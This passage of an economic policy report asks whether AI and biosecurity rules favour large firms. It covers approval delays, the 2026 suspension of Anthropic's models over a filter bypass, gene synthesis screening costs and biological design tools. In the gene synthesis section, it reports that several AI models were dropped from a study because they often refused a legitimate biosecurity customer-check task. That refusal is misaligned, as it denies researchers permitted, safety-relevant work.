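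The AI firms to watch are therefore those just above a threshold. However, we can't tell from the data how many firms stayed small or never started because of the rules. The data also leave out spending on outside lawyers and auditors, whom small firms may rely on more than large firms do.

### What medical approval did to small firms

American regulators must approve a high-risk medical device before anyone can sell it. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern compared the first company to bring a new type of device to market with the companies that followed it. The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process, which implies roughly 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

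The technology's novelty explained little of the difference. Approval times fell when the regulator published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see, but pioneers usually have to apply before any guidelines exist. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they find it harder to pay for the wait.

The first model to reach a dangerous level of biological skill will probably come from a large lab, so the pioneer's extra wait would mostly fall on incumbents. Startups that followed would have a better idea of what reviewers want. A startup with an unusual kind of model would be in the worst position, because it would be both small and first. Stern's result on guidelines applies most directly to AI, because an agency that began reviewing models without an agreed way to judge biological safeguards would be slow with everybody.

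Drugs are a harder case for defenders of approval. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that American drug regulation severely reduced the research productivity of small companies. Large companies also became somewhat less productive, but the sales they gained from weaker competition more than offset this. This is a regulatory moat, and it is the outcome Hviid and Olczak's theory predicts when a fixed cost drives out weaker firms.

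Drug approval is a much larger burden, though. A drug company has to prove in human trials that its product is safe and effective, which can take years and hundreds of millions of dollars. The most demanding package of biological tests and safeguards worked out earlier for Heron, the imaginary startup, costs $5.3 million, and nobody proposes that a developer prove its model useful. An AI rule could approach the cost of drug approval only if it involved very long waits or required proof that no test can provide.

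### Five degrees of control

"Regulation" in this dispute can mean anything from publishing a document to waiting for a permit. The table orders the main proposals by how much power they give officials over a release.

| Degree | Example | Before release | Can officials stop it? | Main cost to a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | California's SB 53 | The developer writes its report | No | Staff time |
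| Independent audit | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | The same; an auditor visits once a year | No | The auditor's fee |
| Government access | Senator Warner's Secure AI Act (bill) | The National Security Agency gets the model 21 days ahead | No | Up to three weeks, and a secure transfer |
| Power to block | Anthropic's June framework; Amodei's November essay | The developer tests, and an outsider reviews its work | Yes, on stated grounds | Tests, evaluators and the risk of a block |
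| Full licence | New drugs and high-risk medical devices | The agency reviews every product | Yes, until it approves | All of the above, plus the wait |

Disclosure rules cost all developers little money to comply with, partly because a developer can treat them as a formality. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another that it takes seriously, and thinks a reluctant company could probably game any risk report requirement.

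Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced his bill in July 2026. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes it as a mandatory checkpoint without a licence. A developer would hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it, and the agency would share guidance that the developer could ignore. Release wouldn't depend on the agency finishing its tests, so a backlog couldn't lengthen the 21 days. The bill doesn't explain how a developer could dispute a result or take part in a classified review, which would be harder for a startup with no staff who hold security clearances.

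The bill defines a frontier model by capability, including what someone "could" modify the model to do, so it could cover a small or open-weight developer regardless of how much that developer spent on training. After a warning and seven days to comply, the fine for withholding access is at least 100,000 dollars for each day the model is on sale. Three weeks of waiting would cost a startup that spends 10 million dollars a month about 7 million, while 21 days of the minimum fine would come to 2.1 million. A court could set the fine much higher, but at the minimum, breaking the rule would be cheaper than waiting. King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass before the end of the session.

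Proposals differ widely on when, if ever, officials could block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June plan couldn't block anything. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would allow a block only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim says the bill would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

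Amodei's November essay goes much further. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report from Mynavi News, sets out the essay's five principles. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Officials could halt any of these steps under a defined procedure. They could also stop a model that reached a given level of capability without security to match.

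### The queue, and whether blocking needs one

David Sacks's "DMV for AI" complaint is about delays. In remarks that Freedom Bunker reproduces, he adds that American aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products, and that China would win in the meantime.

Waits for review can grow much faster than the number of submissions. Suppose an agency has one review team, each review takes exactly 30 days, and developers submit models at random, one every 40 days on average. By a standard formula, a model waits about 45 days before its review starts. If submissions arrive every 33 days instead, the average wait rises to about 150 days. The agency could still keep up with the workload, but with almost no slack. Large labs also release more models than small ones, so they would fill much of the queue ahead of newcomers.

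A power to block models doesn't require a permit for each one, which answers Sacks. Amodei compared AI with cars, airplanes and drugs in June, but American law treats cars differently from the other two. A carmaker certifies its own cars, and the regulator orders a recall if something is wrong, whereas an aircraft design or a new drug needs approval first.

Anthropic's June framework is closer to the rules for cars. Its agency would act on four violations: a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, too little access for the evaluator, or a finding that a model poses a significant catastrophic risk despite its safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The framework also suggests that the agency might have to go to court and couldn't act on its own view of the risk.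 The outside evaluator would review the company's latest risk report periodically, so a release wouldn't normally have to wait for the review.

Amodei's essay of the same month seems closer to proposing a permit system, since it asks for mandatory testing of every model above a compute threshold. A company worried about delay should therefore care more about whether it can release a model if the agency hasn't responded than about whether the law contains the word "block."

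A queue could also form outside the agency. Anthropic concedes that a mature supply of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. If only three firms qualify and the largest labs book them all for the year, a startup can't comply on time. The framework proposes government funding for new evaluators, which would help.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so officials would have to stop a dangerous one before its release. A rule that works like a recall for closed labs would therefore work much like a licence for labs that release open weights.

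### What sixty days cost

If Heron spends 10 million dollars a month, as in the theory section, a 60-day wait for permission uses up 20 million. Some of that spending is useful, because the staff can start on the next model. But if Heron had 60 million when it applied, the wait leaves it four months to find customers or investors instead of six.

An incumbent in the same queue takes in 4 billion dollars a month from older models and expects the new one to add 5%. The wait costs it 400 million, which is twenty times Heron's loss but only 0.8% of the incumbent's yearly revenue. Heron's 20 million loss is 40% of the 50 million it hoped to earn in its first year.

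Both models also lose value while they wait. If competition cuts what a model can earn by 5% a month, each can earn about 10% less than planned by the time it launches. The incumbent has another model coming, and Heron may not. These numbers are invented, but the comparison holds under most changes to them, because it depends mainly on the incumbent having something to sell in the meantime.

Heron could cut the cost by sending the agency an early version and finishing its safeguards during the review. It would also be better protected if it could release once a fixed deadline passed with no response from the agency. Without a deadline, investors have to guess how long the wait will be, and they will probably guess high for a company the agency has never dealt with.

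### When delay helps the followers

Delay can also hurt the leader most, because the American labs are so closely matched. Their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's account of Amodei's November essay.

If the leading company is 90 days ahead of the next one and both must wait 60 days before release, the gap stays at 90 days. If only the leader has to wait, the gap between their releases shrinks to 30 days. It won't shrink again with the next model, because the leader's researchers keep working during the review.

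Amodei's proposed waiting period would do more. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successor, and an agency could extend the period. Common Dreams describes this as a limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. The waiting period wouldn't stop anyone from selling the model. If each wait set the next generation back by 20 days, because older models could do most of the work in the meantime, a competitor that didn't have to wait would gain 60 days on the leader over three generations.

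Amodei argues for the limit on safety grounds, because it would give people time to study a model. Its effect on competition depends on who escapes the wait. Thresholds like those in the state laws would cover almost every company close to the frontier, so the order among them would hardly change. Chinese developers would gain the most, along with American startups that build on Chinese open models. That would hurt the leading labs, so the limit would make a poor moat for them. Still, a rule can slow the leader and shut out a newcomer like Heron at the same time, since the close followers who catch up are mostly large companies too.

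### June 2026: approval by discretion

The clearest American case of officials stopping a model happened without any law on AI releases. The White House had already informally asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that the government had no specific authority to block a model's deployment.

On 10 June Amodei published his call for a power to block. Two days later, Anthropic received an order under export control law, which normally governs sales of sensitive goods abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone. Its older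 models stayed on sale.

The order was based on national security, but the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's cybersecurity filters. The company said the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Most of what the public knows about the reasons for the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing them down. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order followed concerns Amazon's chief executive had raised with the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models.

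Talks turned to a common method for judging such bypasses, according to FGS Global. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence. The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). General access returned on 1 July.

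As the dispute ended, Anthropic offered to let federal authorities test frontier models before release, assign research teams to the government's priorities, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for rating bypasses, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiation.

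The episode doesn't fit a simple story of regulatory capture, because the government used its power against two of the largest labs while their competitors could keep selling. It also concerned hacking, not biology. But the way it ended favours large companies. Anthropic could negotiate with a cabinet secretary while its other products still brought in revenue, and three of the largest technology companies are now helping to write the standard for the next dispute. An order of the same length would have cost Heron about 6 million dollars in running costs and all of its sales, and Heron might not have known which official to contact.

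The main lesson in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* is that government approval of models has no set process. Just Security's essay describes a suspicion that senior officials pick favourites for personal and political reasons. That suspicion would discourage investors in a newcomer more than a known fee or a 60-day deadline, since a company can budget for a fee. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider ways of checking users' nationality, which is another fixed cost.

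A law could reduce this problem by limiting the agency's discretion. Under Anthropic's June framework, an order like this one would have required one of the four listed violations, and the company could have challenged it quickly in court. The June suspension happened without a statute, so voting down every bill wouldn't prevent another, though opponents of all regulation tend to treat it as a preview of what a statute would bring.

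### Private overseers and insurers

Some people who dislike both agencies and discretion want private bodies to do the checking. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private certifiers and that developers choose whether to join one. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The certifiers would compete on cost and methods, and the government would guard against developers rushing to the least demanding one.

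A voluntary scheme can't shut anyone out directly, but the legal protection it offers is worth far more to a large company than to a small one. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that people blame on the developer's model. A company that could lose 100 billion dollars in court should value the protection at 100 million a year. Heron can't lose more than it owns, so if it is worth 200 million, the protection is worth 200,000 a year. If certification costs 1 million a year, the large company joins and Heron doesn't. Heron is then at a disadvantage only if customers start requiring a certificate.

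Amodei opposes the exchange. In a passage of the November essay that thezvi quotes, he writes that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability. In June he was more open to private checking and suggested that organisations authorised and inspected by the government might test the models.

Demis Hassabis proposed another version, a body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal law and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency. An AI body without a similar law and agency behind it would mostly enforce what its members agreed on. Its largest members would probably pay most of its budget and supply most of its experts, so startups would have good reason to ask for seats on its board.

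Insurance seems to burden small firms less, because premiums usually rise with the size of the business, but that may not hold for biological misuse. The damage a model could do doesn't depend on how much its developer earns, so a law requiring 1 billion dollars of cover would apply that amount to every developer. At a one-in-a-thousand annual risk, the premium would be at least 1 million dollars a year, both for Heron and for a company a thousand times its size. If the law instead tied the cover to revenue, Heron could afford it, but the policy would pay for very little of the harm.

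## Gene synthesis: screening costs and market structure

Companies that make DNA to order began screening for biological danger in the mid-2000s, long before anyone asked AI developers to do something similar. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to private groups that wrote screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. Since then, some suppliers have paid for screening while some of their competitors haven't, so the industry is the closest thing to a test of the moat argument. Nobody has shown that screening drove small suppliers out. The published costs are largest relative to price on cheap orders, but many small suppliers sell expensive DNA.

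### How a supplier screens an order

Suppose a university laboratory wants to buy a gene 1,500 nucleotides (letters of DNA code) long. When it opens an account with a supplier, the supplier checks its name against sanctions lists, confirms that the institution exists and owns the email address, and asks what the research is for. The laboratory sends the sequence as a text file, and software compares it with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches, the supplier makes the gene and ships it.

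A person reviews each order that produces a match. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) describe this review in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. The reviewer searches for publications, patents and institutional records that would explain the order, and may ask the customer for a grant letter or a biosafety approval. The reviewer then ships the order, refuses it or asks for more information. Most flagged customers are legitimate, since vaccine research often needs pieces of dangerous organisms.

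Suppliers also have to decide what counts as a match. US guidance from 2010 proposed flagging an order if its single closest match was a regulated pathogen. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, the larger suppliers chose a more laborious method, having a person read the whole list of matches.

### What the checks cost

Acelas and colleagues cite British estimates of the cost per order and test how long one customer check takes. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) uses its own assumption for flagged orders.

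| Check | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the sequence, per order | £0.10 | Acelas and colleagues |
| Verifying customers, averaged over all orders | £0.95 | Acelas and colleagues |
| Verifying the customer, per flagged order | £73 | Acelas and colleagues |
| The same, in the EU study | €100, though some companies report $20 | RAND Europe |
| One person's search and decision on one customer | $14.04 (15.6 minutes) | Acelas and colleagues |
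| The same, with an AI model doing the search | $1.18 (2.5 minutes) | Acelas and colleagues |

Staff time accounts for nearly all of the cost. If the £0.95 and £73 figures are for the same process, suppliers flag about 1.3% of orders. At the $54 an hour that Acelas and colleagues assume, £73 would pay for almost two hours of work. Their figure of 15.6 minutes excludes later contact with the customer, which probably explains much of the gap.

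The false-positive rate therefore matters more than the price of the software. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which lists screening tools, quotes one commercial vendor's claim of a false-positive rate below 2%. At £73 per review, each percentage point of false positives adds 73 pence to the cost of the average order, seven times the cost of the sequence comparison. I know of no independent comparison of these rates across suppliers.

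The AI result needs some caution because it rests on 41 customer profiles, the two human checkers were co-authors of the paper, and one author works for Aclid, which sells screening software. The best AI set-up was about as accurate as the humans (90.2% against 89.0%), but eight of the ten set-ups failed to spot that one invented customer's institution was fake. Safeguards on AI models also got in the way of checking for biological misuse. Acelas and colleagues had to drop several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

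### Cheap orders and small suppliers

The first infectious virus assembled from synthetic DNA, in 2002, cost more than $10 a nucleotide. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. *Safety by design*, a review of biosecurity in synthetic genomics, notes that the cost of screening hasn't fallen with it.

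The table shows the effect on the average order by applying today's £1.05 per order (about $1.40, from the first two rows of the previous table) at three prices. I chose the middle price as an illustration.

| Length of order | At $10 a nucleotide | At 10 cents | At 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 nucleotides | 0.05% of the price | 4.7% | 47% |
| 3,000 nucleotides | 0.005% | 0.47% | 4.7% |

The last column is close to a worst case, since suppliers can set a minimum charge and finished genes cost more than raw DNA. But at any price, review takes up a larger share of a short order's price, because a reviewer spends about as long on a short order as on a long one. A flagged 300-nucleotide order at 10 cents a nucleotide brings in $30 and costs nearly $100 to review.

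New rules extend screening to shorter DNA orders. In 2017, members of the industry's screening consortium checked orders over 200 base pairs (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017, *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*). The latest American policy starts at 50 nucleotides. Customers order short pieces more often than long ones, so a supplier that moves to the lower limit has to check many more orders, and the added orders are each worth less.

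Review is a variable cost, so by itself it doesn't favour large suppliers. A small supplier with 10,000 orders a year would flag 130 of them at a rate of 1.3%. If each review takes 15.6 minutes, the total would be 34 hours and about $1,800. At £73 per review, the total would be about $12,600. With average sales of $200 an order, review would cost the supplier between 0.1% and 0.6% of its revenue.

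One-time costs favour large suppliers, such as connecting the software to the ordering system, training a reviewer and learning what an inspector expects. The savings from AI also favour them, because the $1.18 excludes setup costs. A supplier with 130 flagged orders would save at most about $1,700 a year on searching, which wouldn't pay for much engineering.

Small customers can lose out too. Acelas and colleagues warn that reviewers take longer to check customers with little public record, such as early-career researchers, startups that haven't announced themselves and scientists in poorer countries. Large drug companies rarely have this problem.

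### Who makes DNA

*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) says that four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control a significant part of the market for ordinary DNA in bulk, and that dozens of smaller ones sell long or difficult sequences. It also cites market research that puts American sales at $1.6 billion in 2024 and the American share of the world market at 55%. I haven't found reliable market shares for individual companies.

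There are more suppliers than those names suggest. IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, counts more than 700 companies in 81 countries, including resellers and makers of DNA-printing machines, according to a copy of its map page on Longterm Wiki. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts about 34% of the world's suppliers in China. Company counts are a poor guide to sales, though. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a June 2026 plan for the field, describes the supply of complex genes as concentrated in a few companies and countries.

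Hovde and colleagues think that economies of scale in manufacturing have been the main barrier to entry in bulk DNA, and that screening matters much less. In the specialised market, the chemistry is so difficult and expensive that screening is a small part of operating costs. The table above supports this point, because a long, difficult sequence sells for far more than a short one but takes about the same time to check. A newcomer selling short, cheap DNA would face a heavier screening burden and would also have to compete with the big four's factories.

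Benchtop synthesisers, which print short DNA strands in the customer's own laboratory, offer another way into the market. DNA Script, which makes one called SYNTAX, signed distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan in 2026 (company statement in The Scientist, *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements*). It sells the machine to researchers far from the big factories who wait a long time for deliveries. If the law covered only DNA sold by post, owners of these machines would avoid screening costs, and the manufacturers would gain an advantage over suppliers that screen.

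### The complaint about being undercut

In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. In 2009 five major suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Membership is voluntary, and members follow a common protocol for screening orders and customers. They supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research.

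Hovde and colleagues say that the IGSC represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, and cite an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. IGSC members complain that the companies that fill those orders undercut them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) agrees that the market favours companies that avoid the "modest cost" of screening. RAND Europe adds that screening can slow delivery, and that customers may take their orders to suppliers or countries with weaker checks.

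This reverses the moat argument, because the large, established companies say they pay for screening and their smaller or foreign rivals don't. But nobody has published the price difference between suppliers that screen and those that don't. If undercutting were severe, I would expect the IGSC's members to have lost the market after 17 years, but they still hold most of it. Their scale may outweigh the dollar or so per order that screening costs.

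### The rules up to December 2026

Until 2024, the US government only advised companies to screen DNA orders. In April 2024, the White House science office issued a framework requiring anyone who received federal money for life-science research to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, from companies that screen. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

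The replacement came 15 months late. In the meantime, suppliers had to prepare for a stricter standard, due on 13 October 2026, that would require them to check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the guidance on how to apply the standard still hadn't appeared less than two weeks before that date. Delays like this may cost more than the checks. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest cost of screening was not knowing how much was enough.

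The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarises its terms:

- Researchers with federal life-science money must buy only from certified suppliers.
- A certified supplier has to put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It also checks customers, reports flagged orders and keeps records for at least eight years.
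- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified tool hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's summary lists no exemption for small suppliers, but a supplier with only private customers can ignore the policy.

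The last of those terms could affect competition. A university that could lose its federal money over one order has a reason to choose a well-known supplier, as website owners did after Europe's privacy law. Certification should weaken that motive if small suppliers can get it quickly. But NIST's work depends on funding, and delays in certification would hurt new suppliers most.

Congress hasn't extended the screening requirement to everyone. Senator Tom Cotton's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require screening, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would apply to every company that sells to American customers and would add audits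 and simulated attacks. NTI wants the Congress that begins in January to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, early in its term.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would require suppliers to check that customers have a legitimate need. It was still a draft in July 2026, when Acelas and colleagues reported that no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers. Britain relies on guidance for buyers and suppliers, alongside older criminal law on dangerous pathogens. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers in poorer countries have no mandate at all.

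### Why suppliers asked for a mandate

A DNA company executive wrote in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that synthetic DNA providers, unlike most companies, ask the government to regulate them. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). As ChinaTalk notes, the cost of the rule these AI companies endorsed falls mainly on others.

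Gene synthesis suppliers have several reasons to support a screening mandate. They want competitors to pay for the same checks and want to know what the government considers adequate. They also fear for their reputation, because even a near miss at one careless company could damage the whole industry. These motives are hard to separate from a wish to raise rivals' costs, but that doesn't make a mandate unfair. A company that skips checks to save money leaves the public to bear the risk, so a mandate would remove an advantage it arguably shouldn't have had.

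Melissa Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists regulatory capture among the challenges for screening policy. Hovde and colleagues find this concern "largely unpersuasive". They argue that the market is competitive, that free tools exist and that a new supplier working closely with each customer could document its checks briefly. Their evidence is weaker than their confidence suggests. Two of the three work for an advocacy group that supports a screening mandate, and their account of industry opinion comes from companies and scientists who had already spoken in favour of one.

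Two of their own arguments for a mandate also help the critics. They expect screening to be more cost-effective in America because larger companies can spread the fixed costs over more orders. They also say a mandate would strengthen American suppliers against cheaper Chinese ones, only one of which had attested to following the federal framework when they wrote. Some Chinese suppliers belong to the IGSC and say they screen, so requiring American certification could shut out a few companies that are already careful. A screening mandate may come closest to creating a moat against foreign rivals.

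### What free tools remove

Small suppliers can screen orders without buying software. SecureDNA, a nonprofit service, checks orders for free and flags matches as short as 30 base pairs. IBBIS now runs the Common Mechanism, an open-source tool that NTI and the World Economic Forum started, designed for both suppliers and benchtop synthesizers. Commercial vendors such as Battelle, Aclid and RTX BBN sell alternatives, and some will handle all of the screening, including customer checks.

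These tools have nearly removed the fixed cost of building a sequence-screening system, but that was never the main expense. On the British figures, sequence comparison accounts for 10 pence of the £1.05 average, so a free tool saves a supplier less than a tenth of its screening cost per order. It saves more only if it raises fewer false alarms than the software it replaces. Some orders still go unscreened years after free tools appeared, which also suggests that the price of software isn't what stops the remaining suppliers from screening.

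Somebody also has to keep a free screening tool up to date. In October 2025 researchers reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past suppliers' screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the software's makers had shipped fixes before the paper came out. With a shared tool, one team makes each fix for everybody, which helps small suppliers a good deal as long as the team has funding. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further updates. They also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesis machines.

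Shared infrastructure could also cut the labour cost. Hovde and colleagues suggest giving screeners a secure list of laboratories already registered to work with dangerous pathogens, so that nobody has to investigate the same researcher again. Customers could also fill in a standard form before ordering, such as the one IBBIS has written. A shared list of approved customers would help a supplier with 130 flagged orders a year at least as much as one with 65,000, because the small supplier has fewer repeat customers whose records it can reuse.

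### Has screening made the market more concentrated?

I found no study that measures how screening costs affect the structure of the gene synthesis market. The bulk market is concentrated, but cheap mass production would explain that even if screening had no effect. Most large suppliers screened voluntarily, so no rule forced small ones to match them. Dozens of specialist companies operate alongside the large suppliers, which is some evidence against a strong effect, although we can't count the companies that never started.

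The cost-benefit studies don't settle how screening rules affect competition either. RAND Europe, in a study commissioned by Sentinel Bio, estimates that mandatory screening would return about €6 for every €1 spent, and a British study puts the return at £3.50 for every £1. Both weigh the cost of screening against the harm it might prevent. RAND Europe assumes that a common European rule would keep responsible suppliers from being at a disadvantage, so its results can't test whether that is true.

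A proper test of whether screening costs affect market structure would need each supplier's sales and order counts over time, the date it began screening, and the rates at which companies enter and leave the market. It would also need prices for the same sequence from suppliers that screen and suppliers that don't, along with flag rates and review times by company size. Suppliers keep most of this data private.

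The new American policy may produce better evidence on whether certification drives buyers away from small suppliers. From October 2027, federally funded laboratories will have to buy from certified suppliers, while private ones can buy from anyone. Economists could record which suppliers both groups use before and after that date, much as Johnson and colleagues did with website vendors. If the funded laboratories drop small suppliers and the private ones don't, certification is probably the reason. Someone would need to start collecting purchasing records before the rule takes full effect.

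## Biological design tools, universities and small biotech firms

Most developers of biological AI are small, and the AI laws now in force barely affect them. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences or protein structures, to predict or design molecules. Universities build most of the publicly known ones, so a misuse rule for these tools would fall mostly on the kind of developer that critics worry about. The US government had a rule aimed at these tools from October 2023 to January 2025, but very few models were large enough to be covered.

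### How the tools differ from chatbots

Biological design tools usually produce a sequence, a shape or a score, whereas chatbots learn mainly from text and answer in sentences. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful and can write new stretches of DNA.

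GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains that chatbots might help novices do what experts can already do, whereas some biological tools could advance the science and make deadlier attacks possible.

The tools are also much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Where Epoch could estimate training compute, it ranged from 10^17 FLOP, about a day of computing on one chip, to 10^24 FLOP, which Epoch estimates would cost in the high millions of dollars. Epoch also thinks a lack of good data limits the field more than a lack of compute, so training compute is a poor guide to which tools are dangerous.

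### Who builds them, and with what safeguards

Epoch's survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Its researchers started with about 34,000 papers, used language models to select the relevant ones and extract details, and checked 72 "notable" models by hand. Universities produced the vast majority of the models, followed by research institutes and companies. Companies were far more prominent among the notable models. Epoch had developer information for only about 72% of the models, and it doesn't separate small biotech firms from large drug companies. The survey also misses most models that companies keep private.

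Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard. The survey also counts large language models, which made up more than half of that group. Excluding all large language models, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Roughly 11 of the 17 had some safety training after the main training, and six had dangerous sequences removed from their data. Epoch checked these entries by hand but didn't test whether the safeguards work. An earlier Epoch survey of more than 360 models, which Villalobos and Atanasov describe in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, also found safeguards in fewer than 3%.

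A missing safeguard matters only if the tool could do harm, and many of these tools do harmless things such as predicting whether a drug will bind to a protein. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,131 tools in 76 countries and scored 57 of the most advanced on their potential for misuse, maturity and availability. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) places 13 of the 57 (23%) in the highest category, "recommended action". Another 15 called for a closer look, and 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that eight of the 13 (61.5%) were fully open source. The 23% can't be applied to all 1,131 tools, because the 57 were chosen for being advanced.

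Openness varies more than the field's reputation suggests. In Epoch's survey, 58% of models came with the code needed to run them, 46% with their training data, and only 23% with their weights. Even without the weights, someone else may be able to train a copy of a small model from its code and data.

### The 10^23 threshold

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", a thousand times lower than its general threshold. A company training a model above either threshold had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and its red-teaming results (Federal Register, 2023).

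Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* checked nearly a hundred models against the threshold soon after the order. Only xTrimoPGLM-100B, from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, exceeded it, though more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten. Two American models have since passed the threshold. The table uses compute estimates from *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues.

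| Model (largest version) | Developer | Training compute | Against 10^23 (2023 order) | Against 10^25 (EU) | Against 10^26 (state laws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap and Tsinghua University | 6.0×10^23 FLOP | 6 times above | 17 times below | 167 times below |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale, an American startup | 1.07×10^24 | 11 times above | 9 times below | 93 times below |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute, with Stanford, Nvidia and others | 2.25×10^24 | 22 times above | 4 times below | 44 times below |

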